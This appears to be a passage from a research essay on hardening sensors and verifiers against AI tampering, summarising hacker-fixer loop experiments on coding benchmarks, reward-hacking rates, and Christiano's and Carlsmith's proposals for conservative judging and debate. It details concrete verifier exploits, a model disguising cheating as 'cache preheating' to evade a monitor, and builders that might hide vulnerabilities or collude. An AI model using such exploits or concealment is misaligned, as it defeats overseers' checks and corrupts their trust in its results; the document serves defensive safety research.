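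GPT-5.6 Sol used the folder in 34.5 per cent of tasks without a warning and in 15.9 per cent after a general warning to avoid unintended solutions. The rate fell to 5.7 per cent with a hint that information might have leaked, and to zero with an instruction not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 per cent without a warning to 59.8 per cent after the general warning, and was still 16.3 per cent when it was told not to read that particular folder. Overseers can name only the weaknesses they already know about, so the figures for the general warning are the most relevant to weaknesses they have missed.

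Some of the access without a warning is not clearly cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one such case, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The rates also understate cheating, because the method detects only exploitation of the planted weaknesses. An agent that fooled the verifier in some other way would count as honest.

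Results from this method also depend heavily on the kind of opportunity to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other evaluations of reward hacking. On one, where the tests contradict the task, all four cheated in at least 78 per cent of cases. On the other, none cheated in more than 2 per cent. So a planted weakness measures how readily a model takes one kind of opportunity, and it cannot show whether the real sensors have faults.

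Overseers can measure how thorough a red team is by secretly planting weaknesses in their sensors and counting how many the team finds. Software engineers sometimes do the same with programs, adding known errors before testing and using the share that testers find to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose overseers plant 10 weaknesses, and the red team finds 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 15 real weaknesses and about 3 remain. Planted weaknesses are probably easier to find than real ones, so more than 3 could well remain.

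### What a run of failed attacks proves

If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate compatible with *n* failures at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*.

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate |
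|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

Three failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a sensor is secure, and even 300 are reassuring only if the agent will make few attempts. Suppose each attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. All 300 test attacks would almost certainly fail, but a million attempts during training would still produce about ten successes, or many more if training reinforced the early ones.

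The calculation also applies only to attackers like those in the test. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* gives an example from KernelBench. After the experimenters had isolated the verifier and its timing from the agent's program, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked each of 53 tasks three times blind and three times with hints. All 159 attempts in each set failed. Either set alone would put the upper bound on the model's success rate at about 1.9 per cent. But when the same model could read the verifier's code, it succeeded in 96.9 per cent of attempts.

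Spreading the attacks over many tasks creates a similar problem. If 300 attacks on 100 tasks all fail, the average success rate is probably below 1 per cent, but each task was attacked only three times. If each attack on a particular task had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, all three would still fail about one time in three.

### When to stop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* alternates between attacking a verifier and repairing it. The attacker gets up to three attempts per round and can read about its earlier failures in that round. If all three fail, the process stops and the verifier is labeled robust against the current attacker.

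A verifier that meets the stopping rule against one attacker may still fail against a stronger one. In one run on KernelBench, the attacks came from Gemini 3 Flash, which could not see the verifier's code, and the verifier met the stopping rule in the second round. The experimenters then tested it with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, which cheated successfully in 61 per cent of blind attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

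*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* keeps the limit of three attempts but adds two conditions for declaring a verifier robust. The process must have accepted at least one effective repair, and no earlier attack on the current version may have reached the target score, so a few later failures can't cancel out an earlier successful attack. Neither condition makes three failed attacks stronger evidence that the version declared robust is secure.

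Overseers who plan to rely on a sensor need a stricter rule. They could decide how many attacks to run based on the rate of tampering they can tolerate, and restart the count whenever they change the sensor, because the earlier attacks failed against a different one. The attacks should come from several models and people, and the final set should include verifier-aware attackers and attackers with realistic access.

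As with held-out sensors, a pass means less if it follows many failures. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks still succeed against every new version. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 attacks by luck, so after 20 versions the chance that at least one has survived is about 64 per cent. A team that has needed many versions should therefore use a fresh, larger set of attacks to retest the version that passes.

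Confirming that attacks succeed less than once in 100 million attempts would take about 300 million failed attempts, which is too many to run, so overseers need the principles that Christiano wants. With separate grading, for example, they don't need millions of attempts to establish that an agent gains nothing by rewriting its own copy of the tests. They can examine which files pass from the agent to the grader and concentrate their attacks on those.

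## Using AI to find and repair weaknesses

A capable AI may find weaknesses in its sensors faster than people can repair them. In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano proposes using AI for defence too, to help build the sensors and work out how they might fail. The contest would then be between AI that plans with opaque predictors, in which nobody can tell tampering from honest work, and people helped by what he calls "all the other AI".

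The defenders may have the weaker AI. They can't safely ask a planner with an opaque predictor to design a sensor, because a design might get the best forecast through tampering. So they have to use AI whose work they can check in some other way. Christiano thinks it very plausible that people and AI together could harden sensors well enough despite this handicap, but says this probably depends on further assumptions about the world.

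The defenders also have advantages. They choose the sensors, know how they work, and can practise attacks for months before the planner first tries one. Experiments on the verifiers of coding agents test whether advantages like these can make up for having a weaker model.

### Attack, repair, check and repeat

The experiments use a *hacker-fixer loop*, in which language models take turns attacking a verifier and repairing it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June 2026, gives the models three roles:

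1. The hacker has three attempts to get a passing score without doing the task.
2. If an attack succeeds, the fixer reads a summary of it and edits the verifier or its surroundings so that the attack no longer works. The fixer can't change the task's instructions.
3. The solver tries to do the task honestly under the repaired verifier. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the system undoes the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
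4. The hacker attacks the new version. The loop ends when all three attempts fail or the rounds run out.

The solver provides an honest attempt that the verifier must accept. Without this requirement, a fixer could reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the tests impossible to pass.

One task in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) needed four repairs. The agent had to fix a program that shuts down other programs, called workers. The program should ask each worker to stop, wait, and then force any still running to stop. The hacker first wrote fake shutdown messages, so the fixer made the verifier check the workers themselves. The hacker then rewrote the worker that ignored stop requests so that it stopped when asked. After the fixer blocked that, the hacker started other programs under the workers' names, and later generated replacement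 workers that behaved as the tests required.

The last repair ran the agent's program under an account that could not modify the original workers, and the next three attacks failed. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that had taken no part in the loop, had beaten the original verifier in all three attempts after reading the code, but it failed in all three attempts against the final version.

### Defence by a weaker model

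In the June loop, Gemini 3 Flash attacked and repaired the verifiers, and two stronger models then tested them by attacking without seeing the code. To help the weaker model, the experimenters let it read the verifier's code while attacking and let fixers working on different tasks share their repairs through a common pool. The table shows success rates before and after the repairs.

| Benchmark and testing model | Blind attacks | Attacks with hints | Honest attempts accepted |
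|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 62% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | 44% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 50% → 39% | 76% → 65% |

The zeros on KernelBench are only a partial success for the loop, which needed the experimenters' help to reach that honest acceptance rate. Its final verifier rejected every honest program from both testing models. To save money, the experimenters had replaced the solver with each task's reference solution. This solution never used the standard function for loading custom graphics-chip code, so the check still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. The experimenters then showed the fixer an honest program that had failed and asked it to relax whatever rule had caused the rejection.

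Relaxing the checks in the final version restored honest work without letting any of the test attacks through. In a version from the fifth round, however, relaxing them raised the success rate of Gemini's blind attacks from zero to 61 per cent. A low success rate for attacks at an early stage may therefore depend on checks that the overseers will later have to remove.

The pool helped because all the KernelBench tasks use the same kind of verifier. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* found that all the final defences of the task it tested came from work on 13 other tasks. But the pool also spread a mistake. In the eleventh round, the fixer noticed that the verifier was blocking honest programs and corrected it, which raised Gemini's honest acceptance rate to 94 per cent. In the next two rounds, the faulty check was copied back from the pool, and the rate fell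 to zero again.

Terminal Bench was harder to defend, since its tasks and their verifiers vary much more. The repairs more than halved the success of blind attacks, but the repaired verifiers also rejected more honest work. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a check that the program's calculations matched a reference. This stopped agents from faking a successful fit, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the formula in a reasonable way.

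Repairs can help an attacker. When the experimenters kept the pool but stopped the hacker from reading the code, the success rate of hinted attacks on Terminal Bench rose from 43 to 51 per cent after the repairs, not counting solutions that an AI judge classed as honest. The hints described ways to substitute fakes for the programs that a verifier calls. Without the code, the hacker never tried such attacks, so the fixer never defended against them. The paper attributes the rise to the repairs adding more scripts for the fakes to interfere with.

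### Fifteen rounds on Terminal Bench

The October loop starts with separate grading and then checks each repair in three ways. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task. The system then replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver that hasn't seen the verifier's code tries the task from scratch.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from OpenAI, ran this loop for up to 15 rounds on 102 tasks. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 then fared against different versions of the verifiers, counting every attempt.

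| Version | Honest attempts accepted | Blind attacks | Attacks with hints | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

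So a weaker model can defend against a stronger one, though the defence lowers the honest success rate by about two percentage points. It works far better against attackers that can't read the verifier's code. Two other models that attacked the final versions showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7.8 per cent of blind attempts and 49.3 per cent of verifier-aware ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.2 and 40.2 per cent.

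Separate grading provided most of the protection against hinted attacks, because the hints described ways to interfere with the verifier's software. It provided almost none against an attacker who could read the code and look for outcomes that the tests didn't check.

The gains also slowed. The first two rounds cut verifier-aware success by almost 10 points per round, and the last five cut it by about 0.8 points per round. Even if that pace held, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds. The slowdown is partly due to the design of the loop, which usually stops working on a task once Luna's attacks on a repaired version fail.

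The results look worse when counted by task instead of by attempt. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 could still beat 72 per cent of the verifiers at least once in three attempts if it could read their code, and 18 per cent if it could not. The share of tasks is more relevant to training, because an agent that finds one reliable exploit for a task can use it every time.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports similar but weaker results on 155 automatically generated tasks from SETA. Opus 5's blind success fell from 90.1 to 35.1 per cent, and its verifier-aware success from 98.9 to 74.2 per cent. The acceptance rate for honest work also fell more than in the previous results, from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent for Gemini.

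The loop costs an estimated $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some model calls, so overseers could afford to run it on every verifier they use.

But the 102 tasks favour the method, because the experimenters chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. If a weaker model can't do a task, it can't supply fresh honest solutions for testing the repairs. The results are therefore least informative about difficult tasks, where hardening matters most because honest passes are rarest and false passes make up the largest share.

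### What each part of the loop contributes

The experimenters ran the loop again with parts removed. The table gives Opus 5's results against the final verifiers.

| Version of the loop | Honest attempts accepted | Blind attacks | Attacks with hints | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Hacker can't read the code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
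| Fixer can't change which files reach the grader | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| No separate grading | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| No checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Without separate grading, 15 rounds of repair reduced the success rate of hinted attacks only from 95.4 to 82.0 per cent. A fixer can add checks for each fake program an attacker might install, but it is much simpler to run the tests where the attacker can't install anything.

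Letting the hacker read the code also made a large difference. Without the code, Luna soon ran out of attacks that worked, and the final verifiers were hardly better than separate grading alone. The attacks Luna found with the code led to repairs that also stopped Opus 5 when that model attacked without seeing the code.

Removing the checks on repairs produced the lowest attack rates in the table, so an overseer who looked only at attack rates would choose this version. But the verifiers then rejected more than a quarter of Opus 5's honest attempts, and most of the increase in these rejections appeared within two rounds.

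One check can miss a problem that another catches. In one task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images. The fixer restricted which files could reach the grader, and all 11 stored honest solutions still passed. The fresh solver then wrote another honest program, which failed because it depended on a file outside the new limits, so the system rejected the repair. On its next try, the fixer let that file through and kept the protection against the attack.

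### Repairing once or repeatedly

Collecting many attacks first and repairing the verifier once takes less work. For comparison, the experimenters gathered up to 15 successful attacks per task against the separated verifiers and asked for a single repair. They tested the result both with the checks on repairs (gated) and without them (ungated).

| Method | Honest attempts accepted | Blind attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
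|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, gated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, ungated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, gated | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* compares the loop with the ungated 72.5 per cent in its main discussion. The gated 83.3 per cent is a fairer comparison because the loop also has to satisfy the checks. By that comparison, repeated repair lowered verifier-aware success by 20 points and honest success by 2.6 points.

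Some of this advantage may come from higher spending. The loop cost about six times as much per task as the single repair, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to repetition.

Repetition should still help, because some attacks appear only after a repair. In a task from Astropy, a library of astronomy software, the hacker first replaced the tests with its own. The fixer supplied protected tests, and the hacker then disabled the function they used to compare answers. The single repair also supplied protected tests, but it left that function open to attack because no attacker had yet needed to disable it. With access to the code, Opus 5 beat the single repair in all three attempts but did not beat the loop's final version in any.

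### Why one KernelBench result is zero and another 81 per cent

In June, no test attack on the repaired KernelBench verifier succeeded. In October, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1 per cent of attempts on KernelBench after hardening. The main difference is that the October attacker could read the code. When Opus 5 attacked the same October verifiers without seeing the code, none of its attempts succeeded.

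The June test was also easier to pass because the experimenters collected the attacking programs once and scored those same programs against each new version of the verifier. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* justifies this on the grounds that a blind attacker who gets no feedback would submit the same programs whichever version was running. But an agent in training learns from its scores, so if an old trick stops earning rewards, training will favour whatever still works.

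The two tests also differed in scale and in the models they used. The June figures come from the verifier for one task, on the grounds that all the tasks use the same kind of verifier. The October figures cover 53 tasks, with new attacks on each. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, and a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made the October repairs.

On KernelBench, running the verifier and its timer separately from the agent's program cut the success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks from 93.1 to 3.1 per cent before the October loop had made any repairs. The repairs then cut that rate to zero, but they lowered the success rate of verifier-aware attacks only from 92.5 to 81.1 per cent.

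In one KernelBench task, a hacker that could read the code still found two ways to cheat. The task was to write a fast program for averaging a large array of numbers on a graphics chip. The hacker's first program gave correct answers while the verifier checked them, then returned zeros while the verifier measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check every timed answer. The hacker then calculated the answer once and reused it, which worked because the input never changed. The fixer responded by supplying a new input each time.

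After three further attacks failed, the loop labelled the verifier robust. Opus 5 still beat it by doing the calculation on the computer's main processor while giving the graphics chip trivial work. The timer measured only the graphics chip, so the program appeared extremely fast. The repairs had improved how the verifier checked answers but had not fixed this flaw in the timing.

### Repairing verifiers during training

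A repair loop that finishes before training can defend only against the attacks its hacker finds. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, made repairs during training instead, so that the agent revealed weaknesses as it learned. They trained a small model to write programs for 256 software projects with eight kinds of exploitable verifier. Without any defence, the model rarely cheated for the first 50 of its 160 training steps. Cheating then rose sharply, and by the last ten steps it accounted for 66 per cent of attempts.

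The method checks how a passing program runs for signs of cheating, such as changing the tests or reading stored answers. A larger model then proposes a repair, which must leave the task's requirements intact, make the suspicious program fail, and let known honest programs pass. If the repair succeeds, the system tries similar changes on similar projects.

Lu and colleagues compared repairs made before and during training, with and without this copying. The table shows the average share of training attempts that cheated, and the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

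| Method | Cheating during training | New tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Repair before training | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, with copying | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, with copying | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repairing projects before training, without copying repairs between them, fixed only nine of the 256, because the untrained model hadn't yet learned to exploit the rest. But copying those early repairs to other projects prevented almost all cheating, even though a quarter of the projects still had no repair. With copying, the case for repairing during training is therefore that the model solved 46.7 per cent of new tasks, compared with 41.7 per cent when repairs were made before training. The uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap considerably.

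How the method treats a suspected cheat is perhaps more important than its timing. The program that triggers a repair keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing by disguising what it has done. In a comparison, a monitor instead read the model's reasoning and removed the reward if it detected cheating. The model learned to disguise its cheating by describing reading the stored answers as "cache preheating", and cheating averaged 39.6 per cent.

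False alarms did little harm either. Across two training runs, honest programs triggered 448 repair jobs, and the checks rejected every proposed repair. To succeed, a repair would have had to make one correct program fail while letting other correct programs pass. Tests based only on what a program does can't normally do this, assuming all correct programs behave alike on the tests.

The same detector can trigger a penalty instead of a repair. The penalty reduced cheating almost as much, to 0.14 per cent, but it took the reward from more than ten honest programs for every real cheat.

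Some verifiers were well protected but had only two or three test cases. For these, the system ran several passing programs on new inputs and compared their outputs, just as overseers can compare redundant sensors. When two programs' outputs differed, the repairing model wrote a new test. On 32 such projects, cheating fell from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent.

Late repairs were much less effective. Lu and colleagues began repairing the verifiers after a model had already learned to cheat. Cheating on the training projects fell from 88.3 per cent to zero within two steps. But after 80 steps the model still cheated in 85.7 per cent of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired verifiers, so the repairs had removed its opportunities to cheat during training without removing its tendency to cheat.

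These experiments don't test whether a weaker model can defend against a stronger one, because the model that made the repairs had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the one in training had 4 billion. All the projects were also written in Python, and the agent submitted its work in a single step.

### Whether overseers can trust the builders

AIs that build and repair sensors need their own training signal. If overseers reward such an AI whenever attacks on its sensors fail, it can earn the reward either by making the sensors strong or by hiding their weaknesses well. Christiano acknowledges that training these AIs may be difficult, but he thinks there are many promising methods that researchers haven't explored thoroughly. He also thinks that being unable to distinguish mechanisms inside a predictor doesn't directly make this problem harder.

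The question doesn't arise in the June and October experiments, which give instructions to existing models and train none. If overseers do train builders, they can more easily reward a builder for finding weaknesses than for a sensor having none. Someone can run a claimed attack to see whether it works, and the overseers can then examine what it did. No comparable test can confirm that a sensor has no weaknesses left, so a builder rewarded for reporting none could easily earn the reward dishonestly.

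Even an honest builder may miss weaknesses that a stronger AI will find. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes the loop as suitable for defending against newer models if overseers periodically update the hacker. This gives no assurance that the loop would hold up against a much more capable agent, and the October results show that even a modest difference in ability leaves many weaknesses for an attacker who knows the code.

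Carlsmith, in an essay on restricting what AI systems are able to do, warns that AI used for hardening "might intentionally leave vulnerabilities". If the same model attacks, repairs and checks a verifier, as Gemini 3 Flash did on Terminal Bench, it could leave a weakness during repair and then not report it when attacking. The record would look the same as if the sensor had no weakness.

Planted flaws can test a builder's honesty as well as a red team's thoroughness. Carlsmith lists a version of this test for AI overseers, in which people show the overseers artificial examples of bad behaviour and make sure they report it. People could likewise give a builder sensor designs with known weaknesses to see whether it reports them. If the builder deliberately concealed each flaw with a probability of one in ten, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of reporting all of 30 planted flaws.

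A capable builder might, however, recognise the planted flaws, report them, and conceal only real ones. Overseers could make this harder by using real weaknesses that another team has found and kept secret. Even then, the test covers only weaknesses that someone else has found.

Overseers can also give the finished sensor to an independent model and reward it for each attack it demonstrates. The October experiments included a simple form of this check, since Luna comes from OpenAI and two of the three attacking models came from other companies. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also from OpenAI. When both models could read the code, Sol beat the final Terminal Bench verifiers less often than Claude Opus 5 did. So there is no sign that Luna left weaknesses only a related model could use, though the experiment was not designed to detect sabotage. Sol also judged whether each attack counted as cheating,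 so the published rates depend on trusting its judgments too.

Models from different companies may still share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text. They might also cooperate against the overseers. Carlsmith distinguishes trusted labour, which overseers can assume is not working against them, from untrusted labour, for which they can't. Trusted labour includes that of people and very weak AI. He thinks using untrusted AI to check other untrusted AI may help with weaker systems but would be extremely risky with AI far more capable than people. He would prefer to build up gradually from weaker helpers that people have good reason to trust.

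In the meantime, overseers can favour repairs that they can understand. A builder could hide a weakness in a thousand lines of new tests much more easily than in a rule that lets only one file through to the grader. The experiments suggest that such rules also give some of the best protection.

### From software to physical sensors

All of these experiments used software graders. None involved an AI designing a camera, scale or other physical sensor, so they provide no direct evidence on whether AI-designed sensors would resist attack.

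Hacker-fixer loops are still relevant to part of the problem, because much of what surrounds a physical sensor is software. A loop could cheaply and repeatedly attack the program that signs a camera's images, the server that stores them or the rule that sets off an alarm, as it does with a coding agent's verifier.

The sensing itself is harder to test. A computer can restore a software environment after every attack, but each attempt to fool a real camera takes materials and time. Overseers could let the hacker practise in a simulated vault, where it could make thousands of attempts. Carlsmith points out that such substitutes are weak because nobody may know in advance which features of the real environment a very capable AI could exploit. For example, a simulation that treats the vault's floor as solid won't show that a thief can tunnel through it.

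Reading the code also gives a hacker less of an advantage against a sensor than against a software verifier. A verifier's code contains almost everything that determines the score, but there is no such complete description of a camera, its lens, the room's lighting and everything that might pass in front of the camera.

When a fixer proposes a new kind of sensor, checking that honest work still passes also takes longer. Overseers can test a change to an alarm's threshold by replaying old recordings from ordinary days and counting the false alarms, but a new kind of sensor has no recordings, so they have to install it and wait for data.

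Some weaknesses can't be repaired in software. One Terminal Bench task told the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover the contents. According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, the verifier couldn't distinguish this from ordinary deletion, because both left the same visible result and it couldn't inspect the disk. Similarly, a camera can't distinguish the diamond from a replica that looks exactly like it. A fixer could suggest adding a heat probe, but people would have to build it and attack it with real replicas before they could rely on it.

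## Judging possible tampering by a conservative standard

Even after people have thoroughly attacked and repaired their sensors, someone has to decide whether to believe a set of good readings. Nobody knows how to build a detector that reliably reveals when AI systems are secretly taking control, but in the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano argues that overseers don't need one. He says they only have to judge whether one particular set of recorded actions and observations could be the result of tampering, and they can use "a very conservative standard".

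In the vault, the record would include the camera's footage, the scale's readings and every command the AI gave the actuators. The judges can go through it slowly, replay parts of it and ask other AI systems for help. They can reject the outcome without finding out what happened to the diamond, for example if the footage has a two-second gap in which a thief could have swapped it.

Taken literally, though, Christiano's question always has the same answer, because a skilled enough attacker could have produced any record. A judge who rejected everything that tampering might explain would accept nothing. So overseers have to decide how likely tampering must be before they reject an outcome.

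### How much suspicion is enough

Let *a* be the loss from rejecting an honest outcome and *b* the loss from accepting a tampered one. If *p* is the probability of tampering, given everything in the record, then the expected loss is *pb* from accepting and (1 − *p*)*a* from rejecting. Rejecting has the lower expected loss when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

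Suppose overseers reject an outcome whenever accepting it would do more expected harm. If accepting a tampered outcome and rejecting an honest one are equally bad, they reject when the probability of tampering is above 50 per cent. If accepting a tampered outcome is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Overseers who follow this rule will reject many outcomes that are very probably honest.

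Suppose the AI tampers in 1 case out of 10,000, and a check raises an alarm in 95 per cent of tampered cases and 2 per cent of honest ones. The table shows the expected results for a million cases.

| | Honest | Tampered | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19,998 | 95 | 0.47% |
| No alarm | 979,902 | 5 | 0.0005% |

After an alarm, the probability of tampering is still only 0.47 per cent, but that is above the threshold of 0.1 per cent, so the overseers should reject the outcome. Without an alarm, they should accept it.

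Over the million cases, this rule loses about 25,000 units, with 19,998 from rejecting honest work and 5,000 from the five tampered outcomes it accepts. Accepting everything would lose 100,000 units, and rejecting everything would lose almost a million.

The right decision also depends on how common tampering is. The overseers should accept an outcome despite an alarm if tampering occurs in fewer than about 1 case in 47,500, because the probability of tampering would still be below the threshold. They should reject an outcome even without an alarm if tampering occurs in more than about 1 case in 52. On a task so hard that 99 per cent of passes involve tampering, like the one used earlier to set a target for hardening, a check of this quality could not justify accepting any pass.

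### Oddities that an honest AI could avoid

In the example, the overseers throw away about 210 honest outcomes for every tampered one they catch. Christiano's version of the standard could reduce this loss. He wants judges to search the observations for "anything avoidably funny", meaning any oddity that an honest AI could have avoided while still doing the task. An honest AI can learn to avoid such oddities.

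For instance, a vault AI might switch off the lights while it moves the diamond to a safer shelf. Darkness would also help a thief, so the judges reject the outcome. The AI can easily leave the lights on next time. If honest systems learned to avoid nine-tenths of the behaviour that sets off false alarms, the false alarm rate in the example would fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent. The overseers would lose about 2,000 honest outcomes instead of 20,000, and the total loss would drop from about 25,000 to about 7,000.

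*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar argument about code. According to the paper, giving a low reward to correct code that looks wrong is less serious than accepting faulty code that looks right. The low reward also encourages the AI to write code that works and appears to work.

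Some oddities are accidents. If a power cut stops the camera, rejecting the outcome teaches the AI nothing, and the overseers would do better to give the camera a battery. A rule that rejects any outcome on which two sensors disagree will also catch many such accidents. Requiring the AI to avoid everything unusual also rules out some good solutions that look strange only because people don't understand them, and those solutions may be a large part of the reason for using the AI.

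### Training can teach concealment

Training that teaches an honest AI to look honest also teaches a tampering AI to look honest, because penalising whatever the judge notices favours tampering that the judge doesn't notice. The model that Lu and colleagues trained against a monitor learned to disguise its cheating in this way.

Overseers might not realise that the judge had become useless. Suppose that, after long training, only 10 per cent of tampering in the example sets off the alarm. Tampering now usually succeeds, so it has risen to 1 case in 100. The alarm would go off in 2.08 per cent of all cases, up from 2.01 per cent, a change few people would notice. The overseers would go on accepting every case without an alarm, believing that about 1 in 196,000 involved tampering. The true figure would be about 1 in 109, far above their threshold.

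Discarding suspicious attempts instead of penalising them weakens this pressure but does not remove it, because tampering still earns a reward when it goes undetected. It is safer to keep at least one judge out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept an outcome. Overseers should also keep measuring that judge's detection rate on fresh, deliberately tampered records, since the calculation above depends on the 95 per cent figure being accurate.

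### A debate over the record

Christiano expects the judge to settle a debate between AI systems. One AI would argue that the record is authentic, and another, the critic, would look for signs of tampering. The critic might point out that a shadow in one frame falls on the wrong side of the pedestal. The judge would then need to examine only that frame and the lamp's position, rather than a month of footage.

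A conservative standard makes the critic's job easier. If tampering occurs in 1 case out of 10,000 and the threshold is 0.1 per cent, the critic needs only evidence that is ten times as likely under tampering as under honest work. At a threshold of 50 per cent, it would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely. But a conservative standard also makes it easier for the critic to win with misleading evidence, so the judge should give weight only to points it can check.

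*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some support to the idea that debate can protect a weak judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns from another model's ratings. The experimenters trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Because the problems had known answers, the experimenters could tell whether the model was improving or only getting better at fooling the judge.

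With a single model and no critic, training soon led the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. The model's best accuracy also improved, recovering 45 per cent of the performance gap between a baseline and a better reference, and the improvement lasted for many training steps. But according to the paper, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead unless the experimenters constrain the players. In an argument about tampering, such a critic would get honest work rejected.

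Mathematics is a favourable case for debate, because both sides can see the whole problem and a critic can point to a faulty line. Christiano doubts that debate would suffice if the best plans come from a predictor that cannot distinguish tampering from honest work. The debaters would look for explanations that people can follow with AI help, but the most accurate forecasts would come from a model that provides no explanations. The debaters might not know how the good readings came about.

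Christiano's one consolation is that debate may fail by producing a less capable AI instead of one that tampers. A judge who rejects every plan that the debaters can't explain would be safe but forgo the best plans. He adds that a large enough disadvantage could itself be catastrophic if other developers don't accept the same limits.

Christiano is more hopeful about recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help evaluate the next AI's results. It could succeed where debate fails, but only if people and their assistants can harden the sensors against an attacker whose predictor they can't interpret. So this method depends on the hardening it is supposed to supplement.

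### Signs that an AI has handed the job to something else

Christiano thinks many plans for tampering are frightening only because the AI creates an outside agent to do the tampering. Overseers may have no record of what that agent does, but they do have a record of what the original AI did, and they can search it for the moment when the AI launched the agent.

A coding agent that has to repair one function doesn't need to start a background process, schedule a program to run overnight, rent another computer or leave instructions in a file that other agents read. The judge can reject a background process just because an honest agent wouldn't have needed one, without working out how it might later interfere with the tests.

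The rule is harder to apply when delegation is part of the task. An AI that runs a company has to hire people, buy services and commission software that will operate for years. Its overseers could require it to write instructions in plain language, give each helper only the access it needs, and keep records of the helpers' actions as well as its own. But each helper, along with any helpers it uses in turn, adds to the material the overseers have to judge.

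Delegation may also be impossible to recognise. Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines tiny machines replacing everything in the room. These machines threaten this approach only if the overseers can find nothing suspicious in the actions that built them. ARC holds that anyone who proposes a safeguard must show that this can't happen, a much stricter demand than most engineers would make.

Christiano suggests that friendly AI systems could also delegate, by setting up their own agents to defend the sensors, though he notes that training such systems raises difficult questions. Defenders also make the record harder to interpret because, as Roger and colleagues point out, signs of attempted tampering may mean that an intruder succeeded or that the AI stopped the attempt. A judge who rejects both outcomes will penalise the AI for protecting its sensors.

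### Experiments after the event

If the record leaves doubts, overseers can test the result. An owner who thinks the diamond is still in the vault could ask a second AI for an experiment that would prove him wrong. The AI might explain how to build an X-ray machine, and the image might show that the vault is empty. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ways this could fail.

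Some tampering may not be detectable by any experiment. An AI that has taken over the camera may also take over the X-ray machine's screen, and the owner may be unable to restore either. The AI may also have corrupted the equipment that carries out the experiment, so that the owner asks for one test and sees another, or can't act at all.

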